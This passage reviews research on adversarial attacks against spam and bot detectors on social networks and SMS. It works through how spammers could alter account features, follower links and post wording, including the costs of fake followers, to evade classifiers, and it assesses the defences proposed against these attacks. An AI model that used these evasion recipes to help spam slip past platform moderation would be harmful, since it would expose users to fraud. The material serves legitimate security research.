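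### Turning the numbers into an account

Concone and colleagues describe attacks on one spam account. AdverSPAM lowered the account's ratio of mentions to posts from 1 to 0.84 and the average reputation of its followers from 0.75 to 0.2. Most of the other changes were small, and the share of posts with links fell only from 0.5 to 0.44. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks both reduced that share to zero, which would have removed the links the spammer wanted people to click.

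The mention ratio is easy to change. If the account has 100 posts with one mention each, the spammer can replace 16 of them with copies that omit the mention. The new posts need to follow the account's usual posting pattern, because other features measure when it posts. The spammer can also keep all 100 posts, 50 of which have links, and add 19 without mentions, two of them with links. The mention ratio is then 100 ÷ 119 = 0.84 and the share with links is 52 ÷ 119 = 0.44, so the same 19 posts produce both values.

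To change the follower-based reputation, a spammer has to change who follows the account. Suppose it has 40 followers. The spammer could block 30 of them and buy 30 replacements with a reputation of 0.02, which gives an average of (10 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.02) ÷ 40 = 0.20. At prices from around 2011, 30 followers would have cost at most $1.50. But Twitter eventually suspended almost three-quarters of the fake followers that Cresci's team bought, and if it suspended these replacements too, the average would go back up.

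The spammer could instead keep the old followers and add about 122 new ones, each with a reputation of 0.02. This would also reduce the followers' average reputation to 0.20, but it would raise the account's own reputation from 0.03 to about 0.11. AdverSPAM's solution requires 0.02, and to reach that the account would have to follow about 7,900 others instead of 1,300. Concone and colleagues suggest adding followers with reputations similar to those of the existing ones, but this would leave the average at 0.75.

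The complete solution may also be impossible. AdverSPAM lowered the account's follower ratio from 0.04 to 0 and its reputation from 0.03 to 0.02. If the follower ratio is the number of followers divided by the number of accounts followed, which fits the original values, then a ratio of zero means that the account has no followers. Its reputation, which is based on followers, would then have to be zero as well.

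The researchers suggest that a spammer could make changes by trial and error, or with a search program that uses Twitter's programming interface to post, delete and follow. They tried neither method and changed no live accounts. As evidence that the altered accounts would still work as spam accounts, they show that the overall distributions of feature values remain similar to those of spammers. This comparison doesn't measure how many people would see the spam or click its links.

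### Defences against AdverSPAM

The team tested three defences. One was adversarial training, in which they added examples from projected gradient descent, a repeated version of FGSM, to the training data. This greatly weakened FGSM and made the methods of Cheng, Peng, and Carlini and Wagner less successful, but hardly affected AdverSPAM or DeepFool. The added examples may have been too mild, since they changed no feature by more than 0.1, while AdverSPAM's largest change to a feature was typically around 0.7. Training the detectors on AdverSPAM's own examples would have been a more direct test, but the researchers did not do this. They also could not use this defence on random forests or ridge regression, because projected gradient descent requires information that these models do not provide.

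Magnet uses a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary accounts from a compressed version of their features. If the reproduction error for an account exceeds a threshold, Magnet rejects the account as unusual before it reaches the detector. Low thresholds stopped the attacks, but with thresholds above 0.3, all of the attacks were as successful as they had been without the defence. Concone and colleagues warn that a low threshold could reject many unaltered accounts, but they do not report how many.

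The researchers designed the last defence specifically for AdverSPAM. It rejects an account that the detector labels as genuine if the detector's confidence is too low. AdverSPAM's success fell sharply at a threshold of about 0.75, and the researchers recommend a value between 0.8 and 0.9. They expect this to leave genuine accounts alone, but again do not give the share of genuine accounts it would reject. A spammer who knew about the defence could choose a larger ψ to move the account further past the boundary. This would require larger changes that are harder to make, but the researchers did not test whether that would stop the spammer.

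## Attacks through follower graphs and generated text, 2019–2026

AdverSPAM changes the features of one account at a time. Some detectors also classify an account by its neighbours, the accounts it follows or that follow it. A spammer can influence these detectors by changing links between accounts, as in the simulated attack on POISED, where the spammer controlled accounts inside compromised communities. Other researchers have altered the wording of posts, sometimes with language models. Most experiments of both kinds tested detectors of bots, fake followers, rumours or hate speech, which limits how far their results apply to spam.

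### How neighbours affect a verdict

A graph-based detector uses a set of labelled accounts and the links between accounts to classify the others. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, distinguish two families. Collective classification gives each labelled account a score and spreads the scores along the links. Companies have used this method to find fraudulent users. A graph neural network (GNN) combines each account's features with those of its neighbours, using weights learned from labelled examples.

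The method that Wang and Gong attacked is a form of collective classification. It calculates a score p_u for each account u:

p_u = q_u + w × (the sum of the scores of u's neighbours)

The starting value q_u is θ for a known fraudulent account, −θ for a known genuine one and 0 for an account without a label. The weight w is the same for every link. The detector repeats the calculation until the scores settle, and labels an account genuine if its score is below zero.

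Suppose θ is 0.5 and w is 0.1. An unlabelled account has links to three known fraudulent accounts and one genuine user, so its score after one round is 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.1, and the detector flags it. If the owner adds links to three more genuine users, the score falls to 0.1 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.05, and the account passes. Dropping the three links to fraudulent accounts instead would also give −0.05. In later rounds the neighbours' scores change too, but the effect is usually in the same direction.

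These detectors work best when fake accounts link mainly to one another and have few links to genuine users. But *SybilFrame* (2015) found that many fake accounts on Twitter had no links to other fakes and many links to real users, possibly because their owners were imitating ordinary accounts to avoid detection. The Twitter data that Wang and Gong used show a similar pattern, with 18 million links between fraudulent and genuine users. That is about 124 for each known fraudulent account, while the average user had 25 links in total.

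### Changing links on Twitter

Those data cover 21 million users and 265 million links, each joining two users who follow each other. The 145,183 accounts that Twitter had suspended counted as fraudulent, and about 2.6 million active accounts counted as genuine. The rest had no label. Twitter suspends users for spamming, but also for other reasons.

Wang and Gong assigned a cost to adding or deleting each link. The attacker looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that makes the detector miss all the target accounts, with a limit on the number of changes per target. Finding the exact answer would take too long because every possible link is a separate yes-or-no decision. Wang and Gong therefore let the changes take fractional values, searched for values that lowered the targets' scores, and converted the result back into whole links to add or delete.

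In the main test, the attacker had 100 target accounts, could change up to 20 links for each, and knew the detector, its training data and the whole graph. The detector caught all 100 targets before the attack. The ranges in the table cover three ways of selecting the targets.

| How the attacker changed links | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| At random | 1–2% |
| Dropped links to fraudulent accounts, then added links to random genuine users | 40–52% |
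| Optimised, with the same cost for every link | 85–88% |
| Optimised, with higher costs for links to genuine users | 82–85% |

The simple rule in the second row hid almost half of the targets without any optimisation. It would still be hard to apply on Twitter, because a link in these data requires the genuine user to follow back.

The last row accounts for this difficulty. A change between two of the attacker's own accounts cost 1, a change involving one of 100 hijacked accounts cost 10, and a change involving any other genuine user cost 100. With randomly selected targets, the attacker made 1,855 changes at a total cost of 26,550. At most about 250 of them could have involved genuine users whose accounts the attacker had not hijacked. The attack therefore relied mainly on accounts the attacker already controlled, which is plausible given how many Twitter accounts criminals had stolen.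 However, the costs are invented, and the model assigns the same cost to ending a link as to creating one, although unfollowing someone is free.

Wang and Gong report that the attack still worked when the attacker guessed the detector's settings, used different training accounts or saw only 20% of the graph. It also transferred to other kinds of collective classification and to several GNNs. Nettack, an earlier attack designed for a basic GNN called a graph convolutional network (GCN), was more effective than their attack against the GCN but less effective against the other detectors. An attack therefore loses some of its effectiveness when the attacker guesses the wrong type of detector.

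The attack was least effective on a Facebook graph to which the researchers had added artificial fraudulent accounts. Users in this graph averaged about 44 links, more than in the other graphs, so 20 changes made up a smaller share of an account's neighbours.

### One new account

In *My Brother Helps Me* (2023), Wang, Nie and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied Weibo workers, tested a much smaller change. The attacker creates one account that follows either the target bot or one of the target's neighbours, and nobody has to follow back. The attacker wants the detector to label both the target and the new account as human.

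The attacker doesn't know the detector's design or weights, but has labelled accounts and the links between them. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate GNN on the labelled accounts.
2. A second program chooses where to attach the new account. It also chooses the account's embedding, the list of numbers by which the surrogate represents a profile. It learns to make choices that cause the surrogate to label the target as human.
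3. A third program converts the embedding back into profile values, such as the number of accounts followed.
4. Fixed limits keep the profile easy to create. The new account has no followers, has been active for at most 100 days and follows at most 5,000 accounts.

The third step only partly solves the inverse feature-mapping problem, which most earlier attacks left out. The researchers couldn't convert the embedding back into text, so the new account has no description and no posts. Its profile may also show that it follows thousands of accounts, even though it has only one link in the graph.

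The team tested four GNN detectors on Cresci-2015 and on five portions of TwiBot-22, each with about 50,000 accounts. Cresci-2015 contains genuine users and the 3,351 fake followers that Cresci's team had bought. The full TwiBot-22 dataset contains about a million accounts of many kinds. R-GCN, HGT and Simple-HGN are GNNs that distinguish between types of link.

| Detector | Cresci-2015: targets labelled human | Cresci-2015: new accounts flagged | TwiBot-22: targets labelled human | TwiBot-22: new accounts flagged |
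|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 96% | 0% | 94% | 3% |
| HGT | 95% | 0.1% | 89% | 5% |
| Simple-HGN | 96% | 0% | 75% | 7% |
| R-GCN | 96% | 0.1% | 74% | 13% |

The researchers counted every target bot that a detector labelled human as a success, but they do not report how many of these bots the detectors already missed before the attack. This probably matters little on Cresci-2015. *ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained six GNNs on the same accounts, and all were about 92% accurate or better before any attack. A detector with that accuracy could have missed at most about 13% of the fake followers.

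The TwiBot-22 results are harder to interpret. The success rate against Simple-HGN and R-GCN stayed between 72% and 79% whether the program chose the link or the researchers picked one at random, and whether the new account had a specially designed embedding or a copy of the target's. One would expect this if the two detectors had already been missing most of those bots.

The design mattered more for hiding the new account. The detectors flagged 27–39% of the new accounts when the team copied the target's embedding and 67–80% when it used a simpler surrogate. An attacker without access to the real detector could not easily tell which surrogate to choose. If the platform removes the new account, its link disappears too, and the target may no longer be hidden.

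### Predicting the next generation of bots

A defender could also simulate new kinds of bots before spammers build them. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019), a team led by Cresci rearranged recorded sequences of bots' actions with an evolutionary algorithm, which produces many variants, keeps those that score best, and combines or alters them to make the next set. The team then examined whether the evolved bots could help make detection more accurate.

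This approach could let a platform prepare for a new kind of bot before it does damage. But retraining on evolved bots helps only if spammers later change their accounts in similar ways. Yang and colleagues (not the team that rated features by how hard they are to evade) object that rearranging a fixed sequence captures only part of how bots behave over time.

They also describe a later study, *Socialbots on Fire* (2022), in which a bot uses reinforcement learning, choosing its actions one after another and learning from the results. Yang's team considers the detectors in both studies fairly primitive, and applied reinforcement learning to attacks on GNNs instead.

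### Bots that learn which links to add

Their attack, RoBCtrl, uses 200 bots. They took 100 simple automated bots and 50 "cyborg" bots, which have fuller profiles and more social links, from existing accounts. They created the other 50 with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. The model starts with the features x₀ of a real account and adds random noise ε:

x_t = √ā × x₀ + √(1 − ā) × ε

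ā falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. At ā = 0.9, each feature is scaled to about 95% of its original value and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. The model then removes the noise step by step, which produces a slightly different copy of the account. The researchers compare this to a bot owner who steals someone's profile and makes small changes. However, the output is a list of feature values, so somebody would still have to write the matching profile and posts.

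Each of the three kinds of bot has its own agent, a program that decides which bot should link to which target. The agent learns the value Q of adding link *a* when the graph is in state *s*:

Q(s, a) = R + γ × the highest Q available after the link is added

The reward R is 1 if a surrogate detector then misclassifies the target, and −1 if it doesn't. The factor γ determines how much later rewards count. The agents keep adding links until they reach a fixed budget, and then the researchers run the real detector on the altered graph. The detector was already trained on clean data, so this is a test-time attack, although the researchers call the altered graph "poisoned".

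The attack could add up to roughly 9,000 links to each of the two larger datasets, TwiBot-20 and MGTAB-Large (4% of existing links), 2,100 to Cresci-2015 (15%) and 6,000 to MGTAB (0.35%). The targets were six general-purpose GNN designs, not published bot detectors. The table shows their accuracy before and after the attack.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB-Large | Cresci-2015 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
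| GCN | 79.1% → 71.9% | 83.3% → 70.8% | 91.8% → 63.2% | 78.5% → 76.1% |
| GAT | 85.5% → 54.1% | 83.4% → 72.2% | 92.0% → 48.2% | 73.0% → 72.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 85.4% → 84.0% | 86.5% → 84.6% | 95.1% → 56.6% | 85.7% → 83.4% |
| AirGNN | 72.7% → 55.3% | 81.9% → 72.1% | 94.4% → 45.2% | 72.4% → 72.2% |
| APPNP | 76.2% → 65.1% | 84.0% → 72.2% | 94.6% → 49.3% | 83.7% → 77.1% |
| SGC | 78.4% → 69.1% | 81.8% → 72.0% | 92.0% → 53.3% | 75.8% → 74.1% |

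GraphSAGE uses only a sample of each account's neighbours. Yang and colleagues think it resisted the attack on the large graphs because its samples left out many of the added links. It had no such advantage on Cresci-2015, which has only 14,220 links among 5,301 accounts. The added links made little difference on MGTAB because it already has 1.7 million links among about 10,000 accounts. This agrees with the result for the Facebook graph.

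Accuracy is a poor measure for the two MGTAB datasets. The researchers chose it because they considered their datasets well balanced, but 73% of the labelled accounts in both are human, so a detector that flagged nothing would score about 73%. Five of the six detectors fell to 71–72% on MGTAB-Large, so they may have missed almost all the bots, a far greater loss than the drop of 10 to 12 points in accuracy suggests. On the smaller MGTAB, GAT and AirGNN were no better than a detector that flagged nothing even before the attack, so their small drops are not evidence of robustness.

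RoBCtrl is also designed to change the verdict on any target, bot or human. Anyone can follow a genuine user, so this kind of attack could get legitimate accounts flagged as well as hide bots. The published accuracy figures do not separate the two effects.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. A later experiment in the same study used a version of RoBCtrl that groups similar accounts to simplify the agents' choices. Accuracy on Cresci-2015 fell by 12–20 points, compared with 29–49 in the main experiment. On MGTAB it fell by 5–34 points, compared with at most seven in the main experiment. The researchers do not explain these differences, and the main results come from a single random seed.

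The choice of links mattered. On Cresci-2015, adding the same number of links at random lowered the detectors' scores by only two to six points. The accounts from the diffusion model had a smaller effect. On TwiBot-20, the automated and cyborg bots had already caused most of the drop in accuracy, and adding the evolved bots lowered every detector's accuracy by less than three more points.

Yang and colleagues did not test any defence, but they recommend that detectors look at groups of accounts, as Cresci's team had proposed in 2017. The 200 bots would be a natural test of this approach, since they all link to the same set of targets.

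The graph results apply best to detectors of spam accounts. Link attacks have no direct effect on a detector that reads only the text and URLs in a tweet. They could suit spammers better than many changes to posts, because new links to genuine users don't reduce reach and may even add readers, whereas cutting mentions to evade detection loses some of the audience. The results for fake followers are a weaker guide to detecting accounts that send advertisements, because a detector can also use those accounts' posts.

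### Characters, words and sentences

Researchers usually sort changes to text by the size of the unit that changes. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, use four categories, illustrated here with the invented advertisement "Buy cheap watches":

- Character-level changes add, delete, swap or replace characters, as in "Buy chaep watches". The look-alike symbols in Imam's images also belong here.
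- Word-level changes replace words, often with synonyms, as in "Buy affordable watches".
- Sentence-level changes add, remove or rephrase whole sentences, as in "A good watch doesn't have to cost much".
- Mixed attacks combine these levels.

Many attacks begin by finding the words that most affect the detector's output. DeepWordBug, for example, measures how the output changes when it alters each word, then misspells the words that change it most.

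In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (December 2025), Chai, Liu and colleagues tested attacks at all four levels on three datasets: hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The results below are for the rumour dataset, in which journalists labelled 6,425 tweets about news events. The detector was BERT, a 2018 model that the team had trained to classify the tweets. The attacker knew how the detector worked.

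The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of altered posts that the detector misclassified after classifying the originals correctly. This rate may differ from the false negative rate because it can include harmless posts that the detector flagged after the alteration.

| Attack | Level | BERT alone | BERT with rewordings | Five detectors with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Character | 57% | 16% | 12% |
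| TFAdjusted | Word | 58% | 16% | 15% |
| TREPAT | Sentence | 44% | 23% | 15% |
| ExplainDrive | Mixed | 75% | 32% | 20% |

TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of a post, then keeps the edits that help fool the detector. It was the least successful attack on BERT without the defence, but the defence reduced its success the least. Results from other tests of rewriting by language models have varied widely. Chai and colleagues cite one test in which rewriting fooled a hate-speech detector 90.7% of the time, and another in which it fooled a misinformation detector only 15.7% of the time.

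Character-level attacks can be just as damaging. In another cited study, look-alike and invisible zero-width characters reduced a hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. A platform can remove most of these characters before classifying a post, so this attack is easier to counter than a fluent paraphrase.

### Averaging over rewordings

The defence relies on the fact that an attacker wants to keep the meaning of a post. For every incoming post, the defender asks LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, to write N new versions with the same meaning. The detector scores the original and all the new versions, and the defender takes the average:

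average score = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose a disguised rumour scores 0.2, where anything above 0.5 counts as harmful. Four rewordings score 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. The five scores average 0.64, so the defender flags the post. The disguise relied on particular words or misspellings, which most of the rewordings no longer contain.

For BERT, this reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 75% to 32%. Much of the benefit seems to come from the language model's rewriting rather than the averaging. A simpler defence, in which a language model cleans up the post before classification, reduced that rate to 35% and did slightly better than averaging against TREPAT. Using five detectors instead of one lowered the highest attack success rate further, to 20%.

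Chai and colleagues then built a more elaborate version that gives less weight to a rewording when the five detectors disagree about it, and less weight to a detector when its scores vary widely between rewordings. They also trained the detectors and the weighting program in turn on altered posts.

This version was 85.6% accurate on posts altered by DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted or TREPAT, which were used in its training, and 82.9% accurate on posts altered by ExplainDrive, which was not. Without the training on altered posts, these figures fell to 81.7% and 79.3%. Its advantage over other methods on ExplainDrive was small, since one competing method reached 82.1% after the researchers had given it similar rewordings and the same five detectors.

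This experiment also used one fixed set of altered posts for each type of test, so the attacker did not adapt to the final defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could generate rewordings too, and keep only a version whose rewordings also tended to get past the detector. Such posts would probably be harder to detect, but the experiment did not measure how much harder.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. The method generates several texts for each post and, in the full version, runs five detectors on each text. On a platform with 500 million posts a day, even four rewordings per post would mean generating two billion texts a day. A platform might use the method only on posts near the detector's threshold, but it would then miss attacks that made the detector confidently wrong.

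### From rumours and hate speech to spam

Chai and colleagues did not include spam in their own experiments, but they cite two studies that did. In Li and Chai (2022), which covered spam emails and fake reviews, a character-level attack reduced a detector's F-measure from 82% to 44%. In the other study, which covered hate speech and spam, mixed changes reduced a detector's accuracy from 99.1% to 32.7%. These results suggest that text-based spam detectors have the same weakness, but neither figure can be taken as an error rate for spam posts on a social network.

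The defence may transfer less well than the attacks. Rewording a rumour or threat keeps the meaning that makes it harmful. But spam is often a harmless sentence that thousands of accounts post, or that comes with a malicious link, and rewording the sentence reveals neither fact. Spammers can also change their message more freely. Someone spreading a rumour has to state it, but a seller can remove the product's name and ask readers to send a private message, or put the name in an image.

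The detectors in the rumour experiment were BERT and four related models from 2019, which are small by current standards. A current general-purpose language model may handle misspellings and paraphrases better because it was trained on far more text, but unlike BERT it may also be vulnerable to prompt injection. Current models can also write more convincing spam. An attacker could use one to write the posts and descriptions missing from the accounts in the node-injection attack, and so change an account's text and links together. The effect of such a combined attack can't be estimated by adding the existing results, because the graph experiments changed links and profile values while the rumour experiment changed only wording.

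## Why robustness testing lagged behind email, intrusion detection and malware

Imam's 2019 survey contrasts Twitter spam detectors with email filters, intrusion detection systems and malware detectors, whose security several teams had already tested. Five years later, Concone and colleagues wrote that AdverSPAM "could be one of the first papers" on manipulating social-network accounts with adversarial machine learning. Other researchers did work on the problem in those five years, although the two statements together imply that almost nobody did.

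### How large the lag is

The Weibo study altered the features of paid workers' accounts in 2014, and Erdemir and colleagues altered those of Twitter spammers in 2021. Yet the only earlier overlap between the two fields that Concone and colleagues found was in research on fake news and social bots. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that AdverSPAM was the first attack to preserve the dependence between features calculated from the same raw data.

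A search for "spam" and "Twitter" in paper titles would miss three earlier studies because researchers described them in other terms. The Weibo team wrote about crowdturfing, Erdemir's team wrote mainly about malware, and the team that trained cost-aware decision trees wrote about "security applications".

Nobody appears to have counted robustness tests across all these domains. Concone and colleagues list 32 attacks by domain, including six on malware detectors, three on intrusion detection, three on email filters and none on social-network spam detectors. They chose these as relevant examples, so the numbers do not measure how much research exists. For intrusion detection alone, the systematic review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) found 130 papers by keyword search and kept 61 that dealt with adversarial examples against neural networks.

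The difference from email is smaller. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) discusses about a dozen earlier experiments from two decades. About a dozen experiments also use Twitter or Weibo data, counting those on bots, political trolls and rumours, and roughly half of these target spam or similar abuse. Neither list is complete.

Dalvi and colleagues measured an attack on an email filter in 2004, ten years before the Weibo study. However, email spam had existed since the 1990s, while the first known spam attack on Twitter happened in 2009. Researchers were therefore no slower to begin on social networks after spam appeared there than they had been with email.

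Tests of social-network spam detectors lag most clearly in realism. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a malware detector that was in use. Researchers who attacked social-network spam detectors trained the models themselves, and most changed feature values instead of real accounts. The nearest exception is a team led by Torusdağ, which, according to Hays and colleagues, created bots that could reliably evade existing detection tools.

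Researchers' claims that their field lacks tests are weak evidence, because such claims also help justify a new paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) said in *SpamDam* that nobody had comprehensively tested SMS spam detectors against attack, and another team made a similar complaint about SMS two years later.

### Current tests of email and SMS filters

Email research also had gaps. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that earlier email studies had concentrated on changes to words, and that only one had examined changes to characters. They trained six neural networks as email filters, including DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and attacked them by changing characters, words and sentences. They also tested the filters on whole paragraphs written by AI. The simulated attacker could send messages to a filter and see its output but did not know its design.

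That study covers more kinds of attack than most social-network experiments, but its setup is not much closer to that of a filter in use. The messages came from three public collections from the 2000s (SpamAssassin, Enron Spam and TREC 2007). The researchers built the filters themselves, so the results do not show how well Gmail or Outlook would resist the same changes.

Old data can make a detector look better than it is. Almost all the SMS studies before *SpamDam* used a collection from 2012 with only 747 spam messages. For *SpamDam*, Li and colleagues gathered 76,577 newer spam messages from Twitter and Weibo, where people post screenshots of spam they have received. A model trained on the 2012 collection caught 99% of the spam in its original test but less than 80% of the spam from 2018 to 2023.

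The same team tested an attack through user reports, a route that Imam's taxonomy left out. In a "reverse backdoor" attack, the attacker reports messages containing a chosen pattern as spam, so that the retrained detector flags legitimate messages with the same pattern. A company could use this to block a rival's messages. Poisoning 1% of the spam examples gave the attack a success rate of up to 54%, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

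Ordinary poisoning, meant to make the detector worse in general, reduced the share of spam it caught by at most 1.6% when less than 5% of the data was poisoned. Test-time attacks that used invisible or look-alike characters succeeded 6.8% of the time with one change and 20% with up to five.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, September 2026) went further and tested filters that people can install or buy. These included three phone apps (Mezo, VeroSMS and SMS Shield) and three online services (Spam Hunter, OOPSpam and Plino). The study also tested models that anyone can download from Hugging Face.

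To test the apps on their default settings, the researchers sent messages from a newly registered SIM card to their own phones and recorded by hand which messages each app flagged. The apps could not rely on the sender's reputation because the SIM card had no history. The researchers used only alterations that survived delivery over a real phone network.

Every system missed more than 5% of spam and was vulnerable to altered messages. These results cover only part of a phone user's protection, because operators also filter messages by sender, route and volume, and the experiment deliberately avoided those checks. The researchers found no online services made specifically for SMS, so they tested ones designed for email or text in general.

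Salman and colleagues also trained their own models on altered spam. This protected the models almost completely against similar alterations but left them substantially vulnerable to look-alike characters from other alphabets. Their best defence combined different models and flagged a message even if only a minority of them classified it as spam.

Flagging a message when any one detector votes to flag it catches more spam but also wrongly flags more legitimate messages. Suppose three detectors each catch 60% of altered spam and wrongly flag 2% of legitimate messages, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they catch about 94% of the spam (1 − 0.4³) but flag about 6% of legitimate messages (1 − 0.98³). Salman's team found the same kind of trade-off and recommends different settings for bank messages and login codes than for traffic with a lot of marketing.

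The table compares these two studies with AdverSPAM.

| | Email: Hotoğlu and colleagues | SMS: Salman and colleagues | Social network: Concone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Six models trained by the researchers | Apps, online services and public models, plus the researchers' own | Twelve models trained by the researchers |
| What the attack changes | Text of emails | Text of messages | Feature values of accounts |
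| Real delivery | No | Yes, to the researchers' phones | No |

### Public filters and working malware

Email researchers had the advantage of public message collections and filters that anyone could download. Two teams defended filters against good-word attacks by splitting each email into segments, which made it harder for harmless words in one part to outweigh a sales pitch in another. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, both used the TREC 2006 collection, which makes their results easier to compare. Two other teams attacked the same free filter, SpamBayes.

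Researchers on Twitter spam had no equivalent of SpamBayes, an email filter that many people used and anyone could inspect. The closest was Botometer, which detected bots rather than spam. The lack of such a filter probably slowed research on attacks, though none of these studies measured the effect. Even email researchers did not always need a public filter, since Lowd and Meek trained their own on messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

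Another advantage for malware researchers is that they can run an altered program on an isolated machine to check that it still works. Concone and colleagues describe an attack on detectors of Windows malware that makes only changes known to preserve a program's function, such as editing its header or filling unused space in the file. They also note that researchers often demonstrate attacks on images because people can easily judge whether an altered picture still looks right.

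No comparable program can check whether altered spam still works. A researcher can count its links and mentions, but whether people read it, believe it and buy something depends on the audience. Tests on accounts also face the inverse feature-mapping problem, in which the attacker has to find real actions that produce the calculated feature values.

This difficulty explains why social-network tests are less realistic, but not why there are fewer of them, because intrusion detection has similar problems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that the features of network traffic are highly correlated and constrained, and that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query the detectors. Researchers had still published dozens of studies of intrusion detectors by 2021. Peng's attack, one of AdverSPAM's rivals, was originally designed for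 network traffic.

### Closed detectors

Social-media platforms keep their detectors secret. This has a legitimate purpose, because a public list of the features a detector uses would help spammers, but Hays and colleagues write that platforms may also have an incentive to misrepresent how many bots they host. Because of the secrecy, outsiders usually test detectors of their own, which may differ greatly from the platforms'.

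Researchers can still test a closed detector from outside, as the SMS study shows. This is harder on a social network because the response is much less informative. An SMS app either marks a message as spam or leaves it alone, while a deleted tweet, as in Imam's probing example, could have been removed for several reasons.

The sender also matters more on social networks than in SMS. The SMS team could remove the effect of reputation by buying a new SIM card, but a new social-media account would look suspicious to a detector that uses account age. An older account has followers and past posts that also affect the result. To isolate the effect of a change in wording, a researcher would need many comparable accounts, and the platform might ban them during the test. Concone and colleagues point out that spammers face the same problem, since deceiving a platform by trial and error gives it time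 to ban or blacklist them.

Live tests also raise ethical problems. Unlike messages sent to a researcher's own phone, public spam can reach people who did not agree to take part. Researchers can reduce the risk by using harmless links and keeping tests short, but these precautions make the posts less like real spam. Bulk posting and fake engagement also violate X's rules. These are plausible reasons to avoid live tests, but the studies that introduced simulated attacks do not show how often such concerns stopped a project.

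NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre in Latvia, does some live testing by buying fake engagement and observing how platforms respond. Its *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) rates platforms on blocking and removing fake accounts, removing fake activity, responding to reports and being open about their actions. It also compares the sellers' prices and delivery speeds. This tests real sellers' tactics against a platform's complete defences, but it cannot isolate the classifier or show how much a particular change to an account contributed to the result.

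### What platforms disclose in 2026

Platforms publish large enforcement totals. X suspended 464 million spam accounts in the first half of 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and it told British lawmakers that it suspended 800 million accounts over the whole year (Cluley, 2026). A rise in suspensions could mean better detection, more spam or the same spammers registering more accounts.

X's *TERREG Report 2025*, its report under European rules on terrorist content, gives few technical details. It attributes most suspensions of accounts linked to violent groups to "technology and internal proprietary tools", and refers readers to a separate transparency report for X's rules and machine-learning methods. This passage is about violent groups, not spam, but it describes the tools too generally for anyone to reproduce them.

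Meta moved to twice-yearly reporting in 2026. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists reports on enforcement, widely viewed posts, legal restrictions and, separately, adversarial threats. Meta says it has been testing more advanced AI systems to make enforcement more accurate. Outsiders would need the error rates of the old and new systems on the same altered spam to judge whether the new ones are more robust.

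Totals from smaller platforms are also hard to interpret. According to heise online's *Bluesky*, user reports on that platform rose by more than 50% in 2025, but the number of accounts grew by nearly 60%, from just under 26 million to over 41 million. The rise in reports therefore does not show that users encountered more abuse.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that these documents do not show whether companies are keeping users safe. Year-to-year comparisons have also become harder. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments, cut their length by 45% and changed how it ranks risks. Auditors sometimes disagree with companies about whether defences work. The online marketplace AliExpress rated its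 fraud risk as "very low", but its auditor said the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

### Old datasets and convenient labels

Researchers who cannot inspect a platform's detector rely on public datasets. Hays and colleagues found 58 papers that used at least one of the bot datasets they examined, 26 of them published since 2020. The datasets were good enough for a large amount of detection research, and anyone who had trained a detector on one could also have attacked that detector. Few researchers did, and weak labels alone cannot explain why. A more likely reason is that reviewers and readers accepted high held-out accuracy without asking for tests against attacks.

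Weak datasets limit what researchers can learn from an attack. On TwiBot-2020, a rule that checked only whether Twitter had verified an account was 82% accurate, five percentage points below the best published model. The dataset's creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. An attack that changed the verification feature might defeat a detector that relied on it, but would mostly exploit the way the data was collected.

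Data on accounts caught by social honeypots may carry the opposite risk, making a detector that relies on account age seem harder to attack than it would be in use. Hays and colleagues reached 91% accuracy on one such dataset with a very small decision tree in which the account's creation date was important. Few of the spam accounts were more than a month old when collection began, probably because spam accounts did not survive for long. The dataset closely matches the one Erdemir and colleagues used in size and origin.

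AdverSPAM may have a similar problem. Its dataset has 10,000 genuine accounts and 1,000 spam accounts, the same numbers as a 2013 dataset that Hays's team also examined. If the two datasets are the same, the attack, published in 2024, was tested on spam more than ten years old.

Adding more datasets does not necessarily help. Hays and colleagues found that a few yes/no questions could separate spam bots from humans with 89% accuracy. Similar questions could identify which dataset a bot of a given type came from, so bots with the same label differed consistently between datasets. A robustness result from one dataset may therefore be weak evidence about another, even if both are labelled as containing spam bots.

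Labels assigned by people add further uncertainty. Hays's team cites evidence that people tend to suspect accounts of being bots when they disagree with the opinions those accounts express. Some accounts, such as those of universities or partly automated users, don't fit well as either "bot" or "human". If an attack makes a detector label one of these accounts as human, it may be counted as a success even though the label is arguably correct.

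### Access to data after 2023

Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, which may have prolonged the lag by making new data harder to get. It cannot have caused the original lag, because researchers had collected millions of tweets through that interface for more than a decade. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that X charged $5,000 a month for "Pro" access. Several recent attacks on bot detectors still used datasets collected before 2023.

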